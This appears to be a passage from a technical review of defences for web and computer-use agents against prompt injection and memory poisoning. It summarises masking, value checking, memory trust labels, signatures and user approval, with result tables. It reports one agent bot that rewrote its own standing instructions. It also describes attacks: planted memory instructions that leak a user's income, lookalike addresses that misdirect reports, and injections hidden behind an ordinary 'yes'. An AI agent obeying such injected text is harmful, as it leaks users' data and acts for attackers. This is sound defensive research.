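An uploaded receipt is easy to isolate because the harness can treat the whole file as untrusted, but a web page mixes the site's own buttons with strangers' comments. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) cover the comments, reviews and adverts with labelled placeholders before the planner receives the screenshot. The planner can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the reply must be yes or no, a number, a date or a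 choice from a fixed list.

On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no attack succeeded. Some tasks, such as reporting what feature a user has requested, need free text, which the planner receives only if the user approves it.

The guarantee depends on labelling every untrusted region correctly. Website owners could supply the labels, and 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of the three sites the researchers labelled by hand. A language model can also propose rules from the page's structure with the text removed. Nikolić and colleagues found that this missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8 per cent on Booking.com and 8.5 per cent on GitLab, a site for software projects. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports much worse results for the same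 approach, which left 37 to 44 per cent of untrusted free text visible. That study counted individual items and used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one visible comment is enough for an injection.

Seip and colleagues' own system, SA-CUA, hides everything on the screen unless a rule marks it as trusted. It left no untrusted free text visible on 160 hand-labelled screens, though a sample of that size can't rule out leaks on up to about 2 per cent of similar screens. It also hid 62 to 77 per cent of the trusted items.

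Restricting replies to a fixed type doesn't stop an attacker from supplying a false value. If a user asks for a software package recommended on a forum, an attacker can supply the name of a malicious package, which is still a valid package name. SA-CUA therefore checks values against a source that the attacker can't influence, such as the user's own words, a contact book or an official registry. It derives the expected answer without looking at the candidate, and ordinary code then compares the two, so nothing written in the candidate can influence the expected answer or the way they are compared. An invoice with new bank details would fail such a check unless the user already had a trusted record of them, whether it came from a fraudster or from a supplier who really had changed banks.

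The table gives results in per cent for agents running Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The first three tests contain injections, and the last two are ordinary tasks.

| Test | Attacks that worked, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection unrelated to the task | 4.8 | 81.7 | 61.1 | 88.9 |
| Injection posing as a step in the task | 46.2 | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
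| Injection supplying a false value | 43.6 | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Desktop tasks | – | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
| Web tasks | – | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

No attack succeeded against either protected agent in the 185 test cases with injections. But SA-CUA failed at nearly half of the ordinary tasks that the undefended agent could do. Many of these tasks involve acting on information that nobody can verify independently, such as a laptop feature mentioned only in the seller's description. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private information by mistake.

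Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how well the model resists attacks by itself. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks on Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Sonnet 5 fell for two, each time sending a sales report to an address that imitated a colleague's. Ten cases are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since even if such attacks succeeded 10 per cent of the time, all ten would fail in about a third of such tests.

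Choudhary and colleagues lost far fewer tasks by planning one action at a time. For each action, the planner sees a masked screen and writes a short program that fixes what to ask about the hidden regions and how to use the answers. Free text can pass through only as a reference held by the interpreter. If the user wants to copy a customer review into a product's description field, the interpreter inserts the review's words after it has fixed the action and located the field, so the review determines what the agent types but not where. The model that locates the field also works from the masked screen, which blocks the misdirected clicks that affected CaMeL-CUA.

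Across 400 web tasks, each run five times on three models, Secure-CUA completed an average of 53.55 per cent, compared with 55.12 per cent for an undefended agent and 13.17 per cent for CaMeL-CUA. Some settings showed much larger differences, including a loss of 13.4 percentage points in one with Claude Opus 5 and a gain of 20.4 in one with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks took about three times as long.

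None of those runs included an attack. The case for Secure-CUA's security is a proof that assumes the labels are right, and the researchers wrote those labels by hand for four websites. The sealed text can also be false, because the design limits what an answer can do but does not check whether it is true.

### Labels that outlast the session

These designs protect an agent only within a single task. To keep the bookkeeper's address safe in June, the system must still have the trust label the address received in March. *MemLineage* (2026) reports that Fides, an earlier planner that tracks these labels, erases them at the end of each run. *MemLineage* instead stores the label with the memory entry.

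Summaries are the weak point because an agent's rewording hides that a note came from outside, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a summary may preserve information but must never have more authority than its source, which is the minimum rule from CaMeL applied across sessions. The harness has to attach the trust label, because the model that writes the summary can misreport where its contents came from. The drawback of applying the rule strictly is that one receipt in a long conversation makes the whole summary untrusted.

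*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured the downsides of such protection. In its test, an attacker's email plants an instruction in an email assistant's memory, and 100 harmless sessions follow. The user then mentions something private, such as their income, and the attack succeeds if the assistant forwards it to the attacker. For each defence, a search procedure revised the email over up to 40 rounds. The table gives results in per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two kinds of memory: Mem0, which extracts facts, and a searchable store of passages from old conversations.

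| Defence | Attack success, Mem0 | Tasks completed, Mem0 | Attack success, passages | Tasks completed, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 94 | 85 | 99 |
| Save only the user's messages | 10 | 76 | 5 | 89 |
| Save nothing once the agent has read the inbox | 5 | 66 | 5 | 71 |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 20 | 79 | 30 | 89 |
| Label entries, and block sending after any contact with untrusted text | 0 | 65 | 0 | 71 |

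The remaining 5 per cent may not come from memory, since Das and colleagues recorded the same rate with memory switched off. Labelling with blocked sending is the only defence here that has a proof, but it prevents the assistant from reading an email and then answering it, which is much of what people want an assistant to do. The proof assumes that labels follow the text everywhere, so it doesn't cover an agent that copies untrusted content into an entry labelled as clean.

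A harness that saves only the user's messages would still save the text of an uploaded receipt unless it left out attachments.

A softer approach is to keep untrusted memories but rank them lower. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested adding a bonus to the similarity scores of entries from trusted sources, and found the result statistically indistinguishable from no defence. It concludes that no weight on the bonus was usable for the similarity scores it measured. Presumably a small bonus still leaves a closely matching false entry on top, while a large one ranks useful entries from untrusted sources too low.

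*SMSR* (2026) combines signatures with voting. The system signs each memory entry it writes, which blocked every entry inserted without a signature. Signatures don't help when an attacker persuades the agent to write the false entry itself. SMSR therefore also answers each question several times, using a different random part of the memory each time, and takes the majority answer. In a test where the agent wrote the false entry, the two measures together cut attack success from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent of 150 trials.

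Copies would weaken the voting. Suppose that a memory holds 20 entries and each of five runs uses 5 of them at random. One false entry appears in a given run with probability 0.25, and in a majority of runs with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.25^{\,j}\, 0.75^{\,5-j} \approx 10\%$$

If two of the 20 entries are false, a run contains at least one of them with probability $1 - \frac{15 \times 14}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.45$, and the chance of a false majority rises to about 40 per cent. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents often made copies of a planted entry by acting on it.

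### Checks, expiry and removal

Checking entries before an agent saves them to memory helps only to the extent that the check can detect bad ones. Dash and colleagues tested four existing injection detectors on texts designed to poison memory. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84 per cent of the texts with recognisable signs of an attack, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5 per cent of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't help. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower rules about what an agent may save, and a record of where each entry came from.

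The harness can protect guidance files more simply, by letting the agent read files such as AGENTS.md but not change them. An injected agent then can't do what the OpenClaw bot did and rewrite its own standing instructions. This wouldn't have stopped Ghostcommit, where the malicious file arrived in a proposed change that the project accepted. To catch that kind of attack, somebody has to review changes to guidance files, including any pictures those files refer to.

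Memory entries from untrusted sources could also expire unless the user confirms them. Das and colleagues' attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions, so waiting for newer memories to displace a bad one isn't enough. A copy would have to keep the original's expiry date, or the content would last longer each time the agent restated it. Das and colleagues did not test expiry, which would also make the agent forget useful things it had learned from documents.

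Removing a bad entry requires the same record of origins, because deleting the original leaves its copies in place. The system can use that record to find and delete everything derived from the March receipt. If there is no record, the safest option is to restore a backup from before that session and lose whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. Investigators also have to recognise that the attack came through memory. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) reports that logs of tool calls can be enough to distinguish such attacks from ordinary injections.

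### Asking the user

Many of these designs rely on human oversight. Meta's rule requires supervision when an agent has all three dangerous properties, and Nikolić and colleagues rely on the user to approve free text. Seip and colleagues argue, without measuring it themselves, that repeated requests lead people to approve without reading. Security researchers have known about this problem for years. Meta also warns that its rule can fail if a user confirms blindly.

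If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one injection succeeds each year, the user sees 7,300 requests a year, one of which is malicious. A user who approves everything will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time and will have little reason to start reading the requests.

A request for approval is more useful if it is rare and specific. "Send your bank statement to an address found only on this receipt?" gives the user a reason to refuse that "Allow the assistant to use email?" doesn't. The harness should build the question from the tool call itself, since a hijacked model could describe the same message as an expense claim. People may also miss a lookalike address of the kind that fooled Sonnet 5, whereas a program that checks the contact book won't. It makes more sense to ask people about things only they can find out, such as whether a supplier really has changed banks.

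Asking the user at the start avoids some of the repetition. SA-CUA sends a vague request back to the user for clarification before the agent reads anything, so that it can later check values against a definite request. Foerster and colleagues suggest that users could inspect the whole plan before it runs, although few people will read a plan that is 213 lines of code.

Attackers can also exploit the approval. Dash and colleagues tested texts that told the agent to save something once the user gave an ordinary affirmative reply. OpenClaw saved the attacker's instruction in 67.89 per cent of these cases, compared with 18.25 per cent when the text gave the command directly. A "yes" typed into the chat may therefore authorise something the user never saw. This is a good reason to collect approvals through a separate button that applies to one displayed action.
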